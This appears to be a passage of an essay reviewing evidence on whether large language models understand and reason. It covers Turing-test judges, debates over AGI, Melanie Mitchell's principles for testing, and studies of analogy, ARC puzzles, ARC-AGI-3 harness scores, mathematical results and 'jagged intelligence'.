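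Turing also had more searching conversations in mind. Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Turing compared the two-player version of his test to an oral exam, which can show whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In Turing's example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet, and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. An exam like this should be harder for a machine without understanding to pass than five minutes of small talk.

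### Credulous and incredulous judges

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, thinks the result of a Turing test depends as much on the judge as on the machine. He compares the test to a cooking contest, where a judge who hates blue cheese will mark down a good blue-cheese dish. He also describes a user who chatted with ELIZA while pretending to be Hamlet. ELIZA happened to repeat an earlier remark at an apt moment, which prompted a new idea about the play that was entirely the user's own.

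Rapaport distinguishes "credulous" judges, who chat with a system and notice nothing wrong, from "incredulous" judges, experts who probe for weaknesses. He thinks LLMs have clearly satisfied the credulous public but not the incredulous experts, and he advises judges to err on the side of incredulity. He and Mitchell largely agree on this.

They disagree about whether a machine's inner workings matter. Rapaport argues that it does not matter how a machine passes, because a judge responds only to output, just as we judge people without examining their neurons. If so, Deep Blue's search method and the brain's language network are irrelevant to the verdict. This fairly describes how judges decide, but a system's inner workings also affect what it will do in conversations the judge never had, and anyone who relies on the system should care about those conversations.

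Rapaport himself considers more than output. Alongside his list of 18 requirements for humanlike intelligence, he complains that LLMs lack a reasoning module and an explicit system for representing knowledge. Some of his other complaints are out of date. He says there is no evidence that LLMs can make plans to carry out themselves, which is hard to reconcile with coding agents that draft features and fix bugs once a user has set the task. He acknowledges that LLMs may already meet some of his requirements.

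### The case that human-level AI is already here

In a *Nature* comment called *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026) go much further than Turing's defenders and argue that current LLMs already have artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. All four work at UC San Diego. The Bergen here is Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist, not Benjamin Bergen, who ran the Turing tests.

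Chen and colleagues describe three tiers of evidence for general intelligence, according to an article by Erika Johnson for the university. The lowest, the Turing-test level, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues argue that LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and that few humans would reach the third. They also argue that general intelligence does not require perfection or a humanlike design, and that we credit individual people with it on much weaker evidence.

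Chen and colleagues accept that no single test is definitive and rely on accumulated evidence, so most of their case is compatible with Mitchell's conclusion about conversation. To answer their case, she also has to explain the results in the expert tier. The ELIZA effect does little to explain them, because the correctness of a solution to a mathematics problem does not depend on a judge's impression.

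Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, for example, pigeons trained to pick out photographs containing people could do the same with new photographs, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent experiment, LLMs and people often agreed about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgement, while the LLMs tended to answer confidently.

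This is good evidence that matching answers can come from different ways of judging. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that similar behaviour alone gives "no insight" into whether the underlying processes support general intelligence, which is close to saying that passing the test is no evidence at all. Their own experiment counts against this, because they found the difference by studying behaviour more closely.

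Commenters at Daily Nous raised other problems. Will Conner thought that general intelligence might require forming new goals and pursuing them adaptively. Chen and colleagues had already argued that an Oracle of Delphi that answered accurately, but only when asked, would still be intelligent. Conner found this too quick, and it does little to persuade someone who thinks agency is part of general intelligence. Daniel Story pointed out that the comment by Chen and colleagues defines AGI by what humans can do, but calls it "anthropocentric bias" to expect a body, although humans use their bodies for some cognitive tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the comment moves loosely from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

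### Who is moving the goalposts?

People who think machines are already intelligent often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, by saying that a task requires intelligence and then deciding that it didn't once a machine has done it. Mitchell's account of chess could be an example.

Mitchell presents these changes as learning. Researchers had a reason to change their minds about chess, because they knew how Deep Blue worked and could see that it only played chess. The same defence is weaker for LLMs, which do much more than converse and whose workings are still poorly understood. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers had built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful". So an LLM passing the test is not a good enough reason to drop it without independent evidence that the test was weak. That evidence existed long before LLMs did well, because ELIZA and Goostman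 had convinced some judges.

Sceptics also accuse their opponents of redefining AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, and that some people have since weakened the definition to high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work.

In August 2026 José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues published *The next Turing tests* in *Science*. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), they want to replace the question of whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human with three others. The first, "diversity", is whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. The second, "partnership", is whether working with the system empowers people or makes them dependent and less skilled. The third, "systemicity", is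 whether using it benefits society as a whole.

For many decisions about AI, these questions are more useful than whether a chatbot seems human. They don't settle whether LLMs understand, which still matters because a system's suitability for a role depends partly on how it handles cases that nobody tested. A pleasant conversation provides little evidence about how it will handle them.

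## Do language models abstract and reason robustly?

If conversation is weak evidence, researchers need other tests. Mitchell described how they should work in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, and wrote it up in her newsletter as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She wants AI researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because these psychologists can't ask their subjects how they reached an answer.

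### Clever Hans and the six principles

Clever Hans was a horse in early 20th-century Germany who answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and recognise playing cards. At first people suspected his trainer was giving him the answers, but Hans could perform when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

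The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then ran more careful controls. Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. He had learned to keep tapping until the questioner's expression changed. Questioners gave this cue involuntarily, and Pfungst gave it even when he tried not to. Niven and Kao tested BERT in the same way, by removing a suspected cue and checking whether the ability remained.

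Mitchell's six principles for testing a machine are:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in it.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
3. Vary the problems, to see whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Investigate how the system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish performance (the score) from competence (the ability that the score is supposed to measure).
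6. Study the errors, and take negative results seriously.

She thinks the second is perhaps the most important and that AI researchers largely ignore it. Psychologists can spend many years on one such dispute. In 2007, a team reported that infants prefer a puppet that helps another puppet up a hill over one that pushes it down. Five years later, a second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top in the helping scenes, and found that infants' choices followed the bouncing. The first team's lead author disputed this in 2015. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

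### Analogies in a strange alphabet

Mitchell's work on analogy mainly applies the third principle. A typical letter-string problem asks what pqrs changes to if abc changes to abd. Most people answer pqrt, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of these problems, and concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

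Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether that ability would hold up under changes that should not matter. They wrote new problems using alphabets with between 2 and 20 letters out of place, or with symbols instead of letters. One of these alphabets swaps b and u, so the order runs a, u, c, d and later q, r, s, t, b, v. Suppose aucd changes to auce, and the problem is to change qrst in the same way. The last letter moves one place along, and b comes after t in this alphabet, so the answer is qrsb. A solver that uses the ordinary alphabet will answer qrsu.

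The 263 people in the study did about as well with the strange alphabets as with the normal one on the simplest problems, but the GPT models did much worse, especially with symbols. Lewis and Mitchell also varied two other tests from the 2023 paper, one that involved filling in a blank in a grid of digits and one that involved choosing which of two stories was the better analogy to a third.

| Test | People | GPT-4 |
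|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter strings, all alphabets | 75% | 45% |
| Hardest letter strings, normal and reordered alphabets | 26% | 20% |
| Digit grids, blank in the usual corner | 72% | 81% |
| Digit grids, blank moved | 77% | 48% |
| Digit grids, symbols for digits | 70% | 79% |
| Stories, right answer listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, right answer listed second | 78% | 72% |

The results are mixed. Moving the blank produced the clearest failure, lowering GPT-4's accuracy by 33 percentage points without lowering people's. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference. The story test had only 18 problems.

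Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argue that LLMs fail the letter-string problems because solving them requires working out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and LLMs are bad at counting items in a list. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it did about as well as people on a shuffled alphabet. It used the code only to turn letters into positions. In the example above, qrst would become 17, 18, 19, 20, and the answer would end in 21, which is b. When GPT-4 had the same tool but was told not to use it, it got only 22.5% right. Its mistakes with code also resembled people's, with 38% following a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% for people.

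Lewis and Mitchell reply that nobody needs to know that t is the 20th letter to see that b comes next. When asked directly, GPT-4 could nearly always name the next or previous letter in their reordered alphabets, so it had the information the simplest problems require. They add that letter-string problems were designed to exclude arithmetic.

Webb and colleagues show that GPT-4 could find the right relation once it had the positions, which is hard to explain as copying from training data. But counting doesn't explain the moved blank, because GPT-4 located the blank correctly in all nine of Lewis and Mitchell's checks. Evidence from inside the networks also suggests that LLMs can abstract. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), including Webb, identified a mechanism that carries out abstract reasoning in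 three steps.

Neither side tested a reasoning model, which is an LLM trained to produce long intermediate reasoning before it answers. The experiments show that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were brittle, but they are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

### Right grids and wrong rules

Reasoning models did much better on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle.

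Mitchell's group wanted to know how such models got their answers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, an easier set in which each puzzle is about one basic concept, such as "inside and outside". The models had to state the rule as well as produce the grid. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

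In one puzzle, the intended rule is to pick the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the values that appeared least often. The models receive each grid as text, with an arbitrary digit for each colour, so "second smallest" refers to those digits. Claude's rule fitted the examples and gave the right grid, but it doesn't use the colour's position in the row.

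o3 got 76% of the grids right from text, slightly more than the 73% that people got from pictures. In her newsletter, Mitchell summarised the rules by saying that correct grids came with the intended rule about 70% of the time for the models and 90% for people. The current version of the paper gives more detail. About 27% of correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with unintended or wrong rules, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

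The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify another 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human share of such rules would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since people's rules mentioned objects and shapes far more often, while the models' rules mentioned cells, rows and numbers. But the true gap may be smaller than the difference between 70% and 90%. People also never saw the digits, so the digits could not have misled them.

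When the models received pictures, the scores erred in the other direction:

| Model, with coding tools | Correct grids from text | Correct grids from pictures | Intended rule from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 6% | 24% |

All three models found the intended rule more often than they drew the correct grid, partly because they misjudged the size of the grids. Gemini's 6% accuracy on the grids greatly understates how often it found the rule.

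The rule a model states may not be how it solved the puzzle. Beger and colleagues checked this, and the rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases they examined. But when they ran a sample of puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only a little over half of cases. The rules therefore show a general tendency rather than a fixed method for each puzzle.

### Harder tests of the same puzzles

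The same group later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the digits replaced by symbols such as ! and &. Its scores on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles had tuned the model to the usual digits. Grids of punctuation may also be harder for an LLM to process. GPT-5.2 still kept more than four fifths of its score, while GPT-4 kept less than three fifths when Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank.

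In *PotARCin* (September 2026), Beger, Yi and Mitchell went further by testing each rule in five ways. A model had to write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models on 400 public ARC puzzles. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

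Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 90% chance on each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. More importantly, nobody measured how often people pass all five. The team kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the ordinary way, which is a low bar and a different task. So the 1% to 8% figure can't show that the models are less robust than people.

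The study also found that a model can write down a rule correctly and still fail to use it. When a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, its answer agreed with its program only about a fifth of the time. That low rate is largely expected, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. Requiring a model to pass all five tests also changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score but passed all five nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5.

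Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, found evidence both for and against robust abstraction. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten grids to solve, and tested models that anyone can download. The best model solved 63% of the grids but got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. But inside the models, puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, had similar representations even when their rules were quite different. The models had formed abstractions, mostly of operations and less of concepts such as "inside and outside".

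### ARC-AGI-3

Mitchell and her colleagues argue in the PotARCin paper that the original ARC should not count as fully solved. Newer models have done very well on a different test that is further from anything in their training data. But *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the goal and how the game works. People can solve all of these games, while frontier models scored under 1% in March 2026.

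*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize figures showing that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% and 100% in November.

The two scores differ because of the "harness", which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software that controls a model's tools and what the model remembers between requests. The standard harness lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes, while the adapted one also preserves its earlier reasoning. The effect can be large. According to The Decoder, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize defends a standard harness as the fair way to compare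 models.

The higher score seems the better guide to competence. Mitchell illustrates the fifth principle with Jean Piaget's claim that babies under about nine months don't know that a hidden toy still exists, because they don't search for it. Later psychologists suggested that the babies may know this but forget to search. A model that loses its train of thought after each move is in a similar position, and restoring its memory gives it no new information about the game.

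GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that it built compact models of unfamiliar games, writing the mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. These are close to the simple models built from little experience that Mitchell and Krakauer thought LLMs lacked in early 2023. Training on similar games may have helped, as developers have reportedly trained earlier models on public ARC puzzles. A good next test would be to change a game's rules halfway through and see whether GPT-6 Astra revises its description of them.

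### Problems with no known answer

Success in mathematics is even harder to explain by memorisation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and says the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) recounts how about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026. They took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, an internal Claude model found a way to solve a class of logic puzzles faster than most experts had thought possible. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) says the model found the core algorithm without human input.

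A model cannot have memorised the solution to an open problem. It also cannot have reached the fluid-flow proof by a shortcut like BERT's, which produced a right answer without a valid reason, because software checked every step of the proof. The models may still be recombining known methods, but mathematicians do that too, and Mitchell accepts that it can be creative. It can also be hard to tell where an idea came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the fluid-flow method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

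In her 2025 newsletter post, Mitchell quoted a warning against treating success on olympiad problems as expert-level mathematical reasoning. The warning was reasonable advice about benchmarks, but its example is now out of date. Shortcuts may still explain particular results, such as some of the ConceptARC grids, but they no longer plausibly explain everything LLMs do.

### Jagged intelligence

In her 2026 Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell uses the title phrase for a profile of abilities in which success on one task does not predict success on similar ones. Her argument there does not depend on LLMs being bad at hard problems. Her examples include a word problem about someone who picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then double the first number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis is irrelevant and the answer is 190. Researchers at Apple found that details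 like this made every model they tested perform substantially worse, though those models are now old.

Mitchell attributes the jaggedness to how LLMs learn. People explore the world, intervene in it and care about the results, whereas an LLM learns mainly by predicting text. She concludes that whatever world models LLMs have are "not like ours". In August 2026, before the GPT-6 results, she told Quanta Magazine that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and that researchers still lack adequate methods to measure it.

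People's reasoning is uneven too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 46 open-weight models on everyday problems about cause and effect. Changing a single word often made both groups do better or worse, even though the problem seemed to need the same knowledge, and both tended to fail on the same items. So an odd failure is not enough to show that a system reasons differently from people. Researchers need to give people the same variations, as Lewis and Mitchell did.

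The best recent evidence of jaggedness comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* by the research group Epoch AI (2026). Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 percentage points lower on the real tasks. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

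These tasks come from one organisation, and many capable people would also fail to meet its standard. But a person who could solve a famous open problem would usually know when a first attempt needed more work. The models' success in mathematics did not predict how they would do on research tasks where no software could check the answer.
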